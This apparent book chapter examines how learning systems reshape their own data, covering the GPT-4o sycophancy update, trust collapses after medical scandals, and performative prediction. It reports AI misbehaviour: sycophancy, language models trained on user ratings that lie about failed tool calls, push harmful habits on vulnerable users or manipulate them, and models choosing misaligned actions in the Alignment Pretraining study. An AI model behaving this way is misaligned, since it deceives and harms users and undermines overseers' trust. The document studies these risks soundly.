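Jin and colleagues use "online" for a form of training in which the model generates new replies for a scoring program, not for users. The WildChat conversations had ended before training began, so the new model could not have influenced them. A model that kept learning from its current users could influence their later conversations, and Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it. They leave such a live loop to future work.

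Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) also trained their model offline, despite the word "Online" in their title, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. They used conversations from a fixed period with a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They first rewarded the model for giving a high rank to the item the customer bought, then trained it on complaints and corrections from customers' later messages. On conversations held back for testing, it ranked the purchased item first 42% of the time, up from 27% before training.

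That test scores the new assistant on choices customers made while talking to the old one, much as external regret scores an alternative on the learner's own history. It can't show what the customers would have bought after talking to the new assistant.

The data also underrepresents customers who gave up. The first stage of training used only conversations that ended in a purchase, and the next discarded cases in which the customer changed the subject or abandoned the task. Some silent rejections counted as negative feedback, but customers who left in frustration could still be missing from the training data, as Composer's broken tool calls once were.

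### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

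A rating of a single reply can't reflect what happens later. Someone who asks whether to resign and start a business may give an enthusiastic answer a high rating within seconds, then run out of savings months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

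The tests before launch had similar gaps. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

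OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Errors caused by an update are not independent across conversations. If each of 100 million conversations independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 1 million will, give or take a few thousand. If an update has a 1% chance of making them all go wrong, the expected number of failures and the expected regret are the same, but the actual number of failures is either zero or 100 million.

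A shared model also gives the company fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than there are conversations. Each version of the model resembles a block in the method of Arora and colleagues, where the learner keeps one action for many rounds. With $J$ blocks and a regret bound of $\sqrt{J}$, the learning part of the bound is $1/\sqrt{J}$ per conversation, regardless of how many conversations each block contains.

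OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so 1/√n is 0.45 for n = 5. Releasing a new version every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year and reduce 1/√n to 0.024. This comparison is crude because it ignores what a company learns from tests before release.

Faster updates would not necessarily have prevented the problem. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise it. In that time, a five-hour update cycle could have produced nine more versions, all trained on the same misleading ratings.

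After OpenAI restored the old model, a user who had resigned on the new model's advice would still have been out of work, and any memories ChatGPT had saved during those five days could still have shaped later conversations. OpenAI says memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

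## Reputation and public response

People who never used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could still read about it and trust the next version less. News, regulators and courts can spread the effects of a bad outcome to people with no other connection to the person first harmed.

Suppose a hospital's dosing system gives one patient a dangerous overdose and the newspapers report it. One later patient takes only half the prescribed pills, another stays home until the illness is severe, and then the health ministry orders the hospital to switch the system off. These reactions change three different parts of the episodic model. Let $z_k$ stand for what the public believes about the system just before unit $k$.

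1. Lost trust changes how later patients respond. The next state now follows $P(s' \mid s, a, z_k)$ instead of $P(s' \mid s, a)$, so the same prescription gives a different result and condition 2 fails.
2. Selection changes who arrives. The starting distribution $d_1$ becomes $d(s_1 \mid z_k)$, so condition 1 fails.
3. A halt changes $K$, the number of units. The series ends before unit $k$ with a probability $q(z_k)$ that depends on earlier outcomes, so condition 4 fails.

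Public belief is a persistent state, like resistant bacteria on a ward, but it depends on what people hear about a harm rather than on the harm itself. A false rumour can therefore do lasting damage, and a disaster that nobody discovers has no effect on public belief.

### A dengue vaccine and trust in other vaccines

In 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine posed a risk to people who had never had dengue. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, over 830,000 children had received it before the programme stopped. The paper cites an estimate that 80 to 85% of the children in the target group had already had dengue, which would put roughly 125,000 to 166,000 of the vaccinated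 children at risk.

*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys from before and after the announcement. The 2018 survey covered 1,500 people, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's press release, *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) later used a statistical model to estimate changes in vaccine confidence in many countries up to the end of 2019.

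| Share who strongly agree that vaccines are | 2015 survey | 2018 survey | Modelled change, 2015 to 2019 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% | −23.0 points (−37.4 to −7.4) |
| Safe | 82% | 21% | −23.1 points (−40.0 to −6.3) |
| Effective | 82% | 22% | −23.7 points (−39.7 to −8.5) |

The modelled falls are smaller partly because confidence had begun to recover after early 2018. Both measures count only strong agreement, so a parent who moved from strong to mild agreement counts as a loss.

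The questions were about vaccines in general, so the damage spread well beyond Dengvaxia. If a parent who had lost faith in all vaccines refused the measles vaccine and their child caught measles, no regret calculation for the dengue vaccine would include that case.

It is less clear how many parents refused other vaccines. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* says that vaccination rates plummeted and that this helped cause outbreaks of measles and polio. But *Bridging the Gap*, a study of two decades of childhood vaccination, reports only a slight decline since 2017 in completed vaccinations against tuberculosis, diphtheria and polio. *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* quotes the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which suggest that both the dengue controversy and problems in delivering vaccines may have contributed to the fall in polio vaccination.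 Measles had also surged in the Philippines in 2013 and 2014, as *Progress Toward Measles Elimination* reports, well before the Dengvaxia controversy.

The surveys have no comparison group, and confidence can fall for unrelated reasons. In Indonesia, confidence fell by 12 to 15 points over the same period, partly because Muslim leaders ruled that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine contained ingredients from pigs. Still, a fall of 60 points in three years is hard to explain without the controversy.

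It is much harder to say how much Sanofi's finding alone would have reduced trust. Larson and colleagues note that some other countries only adjusted their guidance, while in the Philippines the news led to political turmoil and the public shaming of officials and scientists. The public and the media also blamed the vaccine for many dengue cases in vaccinated children, although it was only partly effective and some of those children would have caught dengue anyway. So a designer can't predict the loss of trust from the medical harm alone.

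### Tuskegee and who sees a doctor

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly two thirds of whom had syphilis. Doctors told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, ask whether the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study led black men outside the study to avoid doctors. They make three comparisons at once: before and after 1972, black men against white men or black women, and people near Tuskegee against people further away. This helps separate the effect of the disclosure from changes that affected all black men equally, which would also appear far from Tuskegee, and from changes that affected everyone in Alabama, which would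 also appear among white men.

Alsan and Wanamaker measure proximity to Tuskegee in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely distances vary. After the disclosure, black men aged 45 to 74 who lived one standard deviation closer had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors per year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to black women. Their death rate rose by about 3.6% relative to white men and 7.1% relative to black women. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years.

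They also found that older black men became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which suggests they arrived with more advanced disease. In the episodic model, this is a change in the starting distribution. Suppose treatment cures 90% of patients who come early and 60% of those who come late. If the share who come early falls from 80% to 50%, the overall cure rate falls from 84% to 75%. The resulting loss of 90 cures per 1,000 patients does not count as regret.

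Mistrust may also change how patients respond after they arrive. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research on black men with HIV in which those who held conspiracy beliefs, for example about the government's role in the epidemic, were less likely to take their medication as prescribed. The correlation doesn't show, however, that mistrust was the cause.

Alsan and Wanamaker's causal account is controversial. The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016) objects that the effect appears in black men but not black women, who surely heard the same news. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that women had more experience of doctors through childbirth and so relied less on the news. The article also points out that the area around Tuskegee largely coincides with the Deep South, where black men may have struggled to get care for other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker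 reply that access to care was improving at the time, and that their results hold within the South. When they repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, Tuskegee showed a larger effect than 92 to 98% of them.

The evidence on trust itself is weaker. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health* notes that the survey questions about trust date only from 1998, so there is no measurement from before the disclosure of the Tuskegee study. A later reanalysis, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, rejects the original analysis's theory and statistical methods, and finds no credible evidence that the study raised mortality among black men in general.

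Some historians think black patients' mistrust comes less from Tuskegee than from how doctors treat them now. If they are right, mistrust built up in ordinary appointments would still carry over from one episode to the next, so the episodes would not fully reset.

If the disclosure did have these effects, it also shows why a memory-bounded model describes public response poorly. For 40 years the study could not affect public trust because the public didn't know about it. A learner that checked for carryover in the next 100 or 10,000 units would have found none.

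### Halts after one or two cases

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he volunteered for a gene therapy trial in 1999. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that he had little to gain, because diet and drugs controlled his mild form of a liver enzyme deficiency. He died four days after receiving the highest of the trial's six doses. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* reports that another participant survived the same dose.

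*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* calls his death a major setback for gene therapy. A clearer example of a halt across many trials came later and did not involve a death. A French trial had successfully used gene therapy to treat children with X-SCID, or "bubble baby syndrome", an inherited failure of the immune system. One of the children developed a leukemia-like condition in August 2002, and a second case followed. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) temporarily stopped all trials using the same general method, retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. Its advisers met in late February to discuss safeguards, and it eased the ban in April.

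The outcomes of two children in France determined whether patients in other trials received treatment that spring. If each trial is its own series of episodes, $K$ in one trial depended on outcomes in another.

The FDA had good reason to pause the trials. The two children had been treated with the same method as the patients in the other trials, so their illness was evidence about a risk those patients also faced. The pause of about three months gave experts time to assess that risk before more people received the therapy.

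A halt after a single death can also depend heavily on chance. If a treatment kills 1 patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance of at least one death among the first 100 patients. So if ten equally safe treatments were each given to 100 patients, about one would have a death and might never reach anyone else.

The effects of a halt can outlast it, as they did in Japan. In 1975, Japan suspended the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus after two widely reported deaths following vaccination. Vaccination resumed three months later, but rates had dropped sharply. *Cervical Cancer Protection in Japan* reports 13,000 cases of these diseases and more than 20 deaths in 1979.

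In 2013, after media reports of symptoms in vaccinated girls, the Japanese government stopped recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. The suspension lasted almost nine years. The vaccine remained free, but the vaccination rate fell from almost 70% to 1.6% among girls born in 2001 and 0.2% among those born in 2003. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* concludes that later vaccination probably can't prevent all the resulting cancers and deaths.

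Public reaction can also end a harmful programme. The Tuskegee study stopped in 1972 because its exposure caused an outcry. By then, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, 40 wives had caught it and 19 children had been born with it. An earlier outcry would have prevented some of these deaths and infections.

### How a halt lowers recorded regret

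Suppose a hospital plans to treat 10,000 patients with a learning system. The system cures 70% of patients, the best policy would cure 75%, and the older care they would otherwise get cures 60%. The system has treated 1,000 patients when a regulator stops it after a widely reported death.

Write $v^*$, $v$ and $v_0$ for the cure rates of the best policy, the system and the older care, $N$ for the planned number of patients and $k$ for the number treated before the halt. Then

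$$\text{recorded regret} = k\,(v^* - v), \qquad \text{full shortfall} = k\,(v^* - v) + (N-k)(v^* - v_0).$$

The recorded regret is 50, compared with 500 if the system had treated everyone. But the 9,000 remaining patients get the older care, which adds 1,350 to the shortfall, for a total of 1,400 cures. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a worse system, which cures 50%.

| System's cure rate | Recorded regret without halt | Recorded regret with halt | Full shortfall without halt | Full shortfall with halt |
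|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 50 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 2,500 | 1,600 |

Stopping the better system leads to 900 fewer cures, while stopping the worse one leads to 900 more. Recorded regret falls by 90% in both cases, so it doesn't indicate whether the halt was a good decision. The 9,000 remaining patients never become episodes, unlike the departing users in the recommender model.

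The cap on a single loss also fails. The death that led to the halt adds at most 1 to the recorded regret, but when the system cures 70% of patients, the halt also results in 900 fewer cures.

A regulator with access to the full record could usually tell the two systems apart. After 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the cure rate is about 3 percentage points, much smaller than the difference between 70% and 50%. After 10 patients it is about 30 points, so a short pause to gather evidence is easier to justify than a permanent ban.

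The hospital could instead count all 10,000 planned patients and score those who come after the halt on the older care they receive. This is a more honest way to count, but an early death could then make sublinear regret impossible, much as a bad first action did in the earlier impossibility proof.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

A chatbot company faces a similar risk from a small number of conversations. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. Florida had sued in June.

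States suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them.

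The states suing OpenAI are requesting remedies that would reach far beyond the users they say ChatGPT harmed. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits seek penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT operates. Some of the demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless they can be shown to align with human values.

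An order to change ChatGPT could rule out some replies in every conversation without ending the series of conversations. The effect of such an order might not show up in a regret calculation, which measures the gap between the system's score and that of the best policy. If the best policy must obey the same restriction, its score changes too, and the gap may stay the same whether the restriction prevents a suicide or blocks useful medical advice.

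In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. Teenagers who had never had a harmful conversation got the protections too. The change came after the Florida suit, but the timing alone doesn't show that the suit caused it.

Fortune notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may date from before August. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the protections for teenagers don't work as intended. That finding doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the harms the states allege.

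Public response to one company can also affect others. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. If they do, complaints about Instagram will have helped change other companies' services.

### Public text as training data

Reports about a chatbot may also affect its successors, because companies train language models on text from the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI can change how a model behaves. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented articles, stories and papers, which showed AI systems behaving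 badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered scenarios based on articles about AI safety, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

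| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on the textbook scenarios. After all four models had the same further training as assistants, the model trained with that text chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such text that led to a lasting increase in misaligned actions. The extra text about good behaviour had a much larger and lasting effect. After the further training, the model trained with it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

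If the same thing happens with real reports, one version's conduct could influence later versions without passing through the company's records. News coverage would then be a second route for learning, outside the update rule the designers chose. The regret proof doesn't cover this route, and a model might learn from it the behaviour people were complaining about.

The experiment does not show that a single scandal could have this effect. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article scenario, and the invented text totaled more than 5 billion tokens per model. Coverage of any one incident would normally be a far smaller share of the training text.

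## Low regret in a population that responds to the learner

A company helps produce its own data when its chatbot's behavior ends up in the next version's training text. So does a hospital whose treatments breed resistant bacteria, or a video platform that gets its viewers into the habit of staying up late. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple mathematical model of this feedback for systems that make forecasts. Forecasts often change the thing they forecast, as when drivers hear that a road is clear, all take it, and block it.

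### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce once a company deploys it. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on one data point $z$, its average loss in use is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\;\ell(z;\theta).$$

This is the performative risk. The model appears in it twice, because it makes the forecasts and also influences the outcomes.

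A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ has the lowest loss on the data that it produced itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\;\ell(z;\theta_{\text{PS}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\;\ell(z;\theta') \quad \text{for every model } \theta'.$$

A company that deploys a stable model, collects fresh data and retrains gets the same model back. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that data from one model are enough to check whether it is stable. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), because the data never contradict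 them, even when a better model exists.

### A forecast that changes clicks

In a constructed example, a video service forecasts that a user will click on a video with probability $\theta$, and shows the video more prominently when the forecast is high. The user clicks with probability $0.3 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

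The stable forecast solves $\theta = 0.3 + 0.5\theta$, which gives 0.6. Users then click 60% of the time, exactly as forecast, and the average loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But the performative risk works out at

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = 0.30 - 0.10\,\theta,$$

so the forecast with the lowest loss is 1, the highest possible. Users then click 80% of the time. The loss is 0 for a click and 1 otherwise, or 0.20 on average. This forecast is 20 percentage points too high, and it still has the lower loss, because people who click 80% of the time are easier to predict than people who click 60% of the time.

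The table gives the totals for 10,000 users. External regret here holds every click fixed, including the user's reaction to the current forecast, while policy regret allows the clicks to change with the forecast.

| Forecast for every user | Clicks | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (stable) | 6,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 (optimal) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |

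Retraining moves the forecast away from the optimum. Suppose the service starts with a forecast of 1 and retrains on its latest data. The forecast moves to 0.8, the observed click rate, then to 0.7, 0.65 and so on towards 0.6. On the data in hand, the first change seems to cut the loss from 0.20 to 0.16, but once users respond to the new forecast, the loss is 0.22. Each later update also seems to reduce the loss but increases it once users respond.

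A stronger response can make the stable forecast the worst one available. If users click with probability $0.1 + 0.8\theta$, the stable forecast is 0.5 and its loss is 0.25, higher than that of any other forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have a loss of 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all, and the gap between its risk and the lowest achievable risk can be arbitrarily large.

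Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable loss functions, stable models are close to optimal when people respond weakly and smoothly. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends this result to populations whose response also depends on their current condition, such as loan applicants who adapt slowly to a bank's new criteria.

### Why low regret leads to stability

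Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that any algorithm with vanishing external regret ends up stable in this sense, however the population responds. Their learner works in rounds:

1. It deploys a model $\theta_t$, which it computes from earlier data by a fixed rule.
2. People respond, and the learner observes a data point $z_t$ from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$.
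3. It works out the loss that each model would have had on $z_t$, and updates.

After $T$ rounds, the learner has deployed $T$ models. Let $\mu$ be the mixture that picks one of them at random. If the external regret is at most $\text{Regret}_T$, then, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta') + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

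If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so no single model would do noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces.

The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative. The difference between their average losses is the difference on the data points the learner saw, plus a sampling error. The regret bound limits the first part. The sampling error averages to zero because the learner fixed each model before seeing that round's data point. Neither step depends on how $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ varies with $\theta$, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly people respond, whereas earlier theorems required a weak, smooth response.

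In the click example, the learner can forecast the average click rate so far. Farina and Perdomo's bound for this kind of retraining is then $(\ln T + 1)/T$. After 10,000 users, the mixture is within about 0.001 of being stable, but its loss is still about 0.04 above the lowest possible.

The theorem needs a mixture because a single stable model may not exist. The hospital that retrained its risk model every year had no stable model, so its predictions for patients with the warning sign alternated between 30% and 10%. If it retrains on all its past records instead, the prediction settles near 20%, the threshold for treatment. It is slightly above the threshold in some years and slightly below in others, so doctors treat these patients in about half of the years. Across all years, 20% of these patients deteriorate, and no fixed prediction fits that record better than 20%.

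Retraining on all the records has given the hospital a stable mixture and a steady forecast, but an average of 200 patients a year still deteriorate, the same number as under the alternating predictions. The average would be 100 if doctors treated everyone.

Farina and Perdomo extend the result to responses that depend on every model deployed so far. A learner with vanishing external regret still does about as well on the data it produced as any single model would have done on the same data. Suppose a music service's early playlists permanently narrow its listeners' tastes. The theorem still applies, and low regret may be easier to achieve because people with narrow tastes are easier to predict.

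Low regret therefore shows that the learner fits the population it has helped to shape, but not that the population is in a good state, because the guarantee holds whether the learner has helped that population or harmed it. The theorem also assumes that the learner can score every model on each outcome. A forecaster can do this, but a hospital that gave a patient drug B doesn't know how that patient would have done on drug A.

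### When the score includes the learner's effects

One remedy is to score each model on the data it would have produced. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) does this with performative regret, which compares the learner with the performatively optimal model. Methods that settle on stable models generally fail by this measure. The learner has to deploy different models to find out how people react, but it can use the data from each deployment to rule out some bad models without deploying them. If the response is smooth enough, performative regret grows more slowly than the number of deployments.

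In the click example, such a learner would settle on a forecast of 1, which has the lowest loss because it changes people.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) lets the designer choose either target in a population that also drifts for outside reasons. Stability regret compares the learner with the current stable model, and optimality regret compares it with the current optimal one. In the click example, always forecasting 1 has a stability regret of −400, so a learner can lower even its stability regret by raising clicks.

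The learner may reduce its loss by changing the population in a way that nobody would want. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives a lending example in which the forecast affects repayment. As an illustration, suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another repay when the lender makes the same forecast for both, and each percentage point of difference between the forecasts adds 0.4 points to the difference in repayment. The stable forecasts are 33% and 67%, which match the repayment rates they produce. The forecasts with the lowest loss are 0% and 100%, under which 20% and 80% repay, so the lender improves its score by lowering the first group's repayment rate from 33% to 20%.

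A company may also profit directly from the change. If the video service is paid per click, moving users from 60% to 80% raises its income by a third. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, warns that firms whose predictions strongly affect people can steer those people towards whatever is more profitable.

Yet in the two-treatment example, the hospital needed a learner that took account of its own effects, because one that ignored them would have given everyone drug B and cured 500 fewer people. A learner that treats units as independent ignores carryover, including resistance and lost trust. A learner scored on carryover can raise its score by reducing resistance, but it can also do so by making people more predictable or more dependent, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

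### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the first experiments on this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by the algorithm itself, called active non-stationarity in earlier sections. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

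Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A recommender that learns from one click at a time gets no credit for how it changed a user last week, so its incentive to change users is present but hidden. A designer who doesn't know that the training method hides this incentive may switch to a method that reveals it.

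They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to detect this.

In the prediction test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes less variable on the next round. The learner fails if it makes a less accurate forecast now to get an easier task later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should defect every time, which counts as passing. Constant cooperation fails the test but earns more in the long run, averaging 0 per round compared with −0.5 for constant defection.

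Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often failed, even though the reward was the same. A learner that happens to cooperate receives the benefits a round later, so it scores well and gets copied. Learners failed more often with larger populations and more frequent copying.

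Selection wasn't the only cause. A simple learning rule with no population and no weight on future rewards failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection mostly followed defection and earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better, even though defecting would have earned more on any given round. Giving future rewards no weight is not enough to prevent this failure when a learner's past actions still affect its present state.

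The proposed fix is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Each learner leaves before it can benefit from the changes it made, and another learner encounters those changes instead. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

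A reset has a similar effect on a service that treats each user as an episode. The learner moves on to a new person and never gets the later benefit of what it did for the last one.

Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more, and it changed both their interests and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, above 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training.

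In this simulation, every recommendation changes someone's interests, regardless of what the learner gains from it, so removing the incentive could at best have prevented part of the change. Krueger and colleagues conclude that designers also need other remedies.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

Later work shows that a learner can manipulate people without optimizing beyond a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each conversation lasted one or two turns and started afresh, which satisfied the assumption that episodes reset.

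Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.

The encouragement didn't depend on every user rewarding it. Williams and colleagues reran the second setting with only 2% of users willing to rate a harmful answer highly. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Among 10,000 users, 200 would receive dangerous advice from a system that looks fine on average. The models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed.

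Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying but started to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

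The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that manipulation would be rewarded. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, users who took up a harmful activity on the model's advice enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The experiments show what behavior training can produce when some ratings reward harm, but not how often real ratings do. Training over conversations of up to ten turns didn't make the models significantly worse, but training was unstable at that length, so this result is only weakly reassuring.

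*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence from a live test of a chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions from users. Each version received at least a million prompts. A moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original, and an aggressive version received 28% more, but the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The gains were largest in role-play, companionship and relationship support, where a user's liking for a reply is an especially poor guide to its effects. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a similar cause.

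Chatbots can also change people in ways that outlast a conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot was instructed to push people's moral judgements up or down. The experiment had 53 participants, and 47 provided follow-up data. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and finds that emotional support from AI shifted preferences even in people who hadn't chosen it. Neither chatbot was learning from these people to earn a reward, so the studies bear on whether such influence is possible but not on whether training would produce it, which the simulations address.

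### The episode boundary as a safeguard

The argument for short episodes is that a learner can't gain from changes whose benefits arrive after its score is final. Suppose a video service's learner can build a habit that reduces a user's clicks by 5 in the current session and adds 1 click to each later one. If it builds the habit in the first of the user's 50 sessions, it gains 44 clicks overall. The learner will do this if its episode covers all 50 sessions, but not if it covers only one.

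Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and can then earn a higher average reward than is possible without the switch. If the system scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

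In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after that. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

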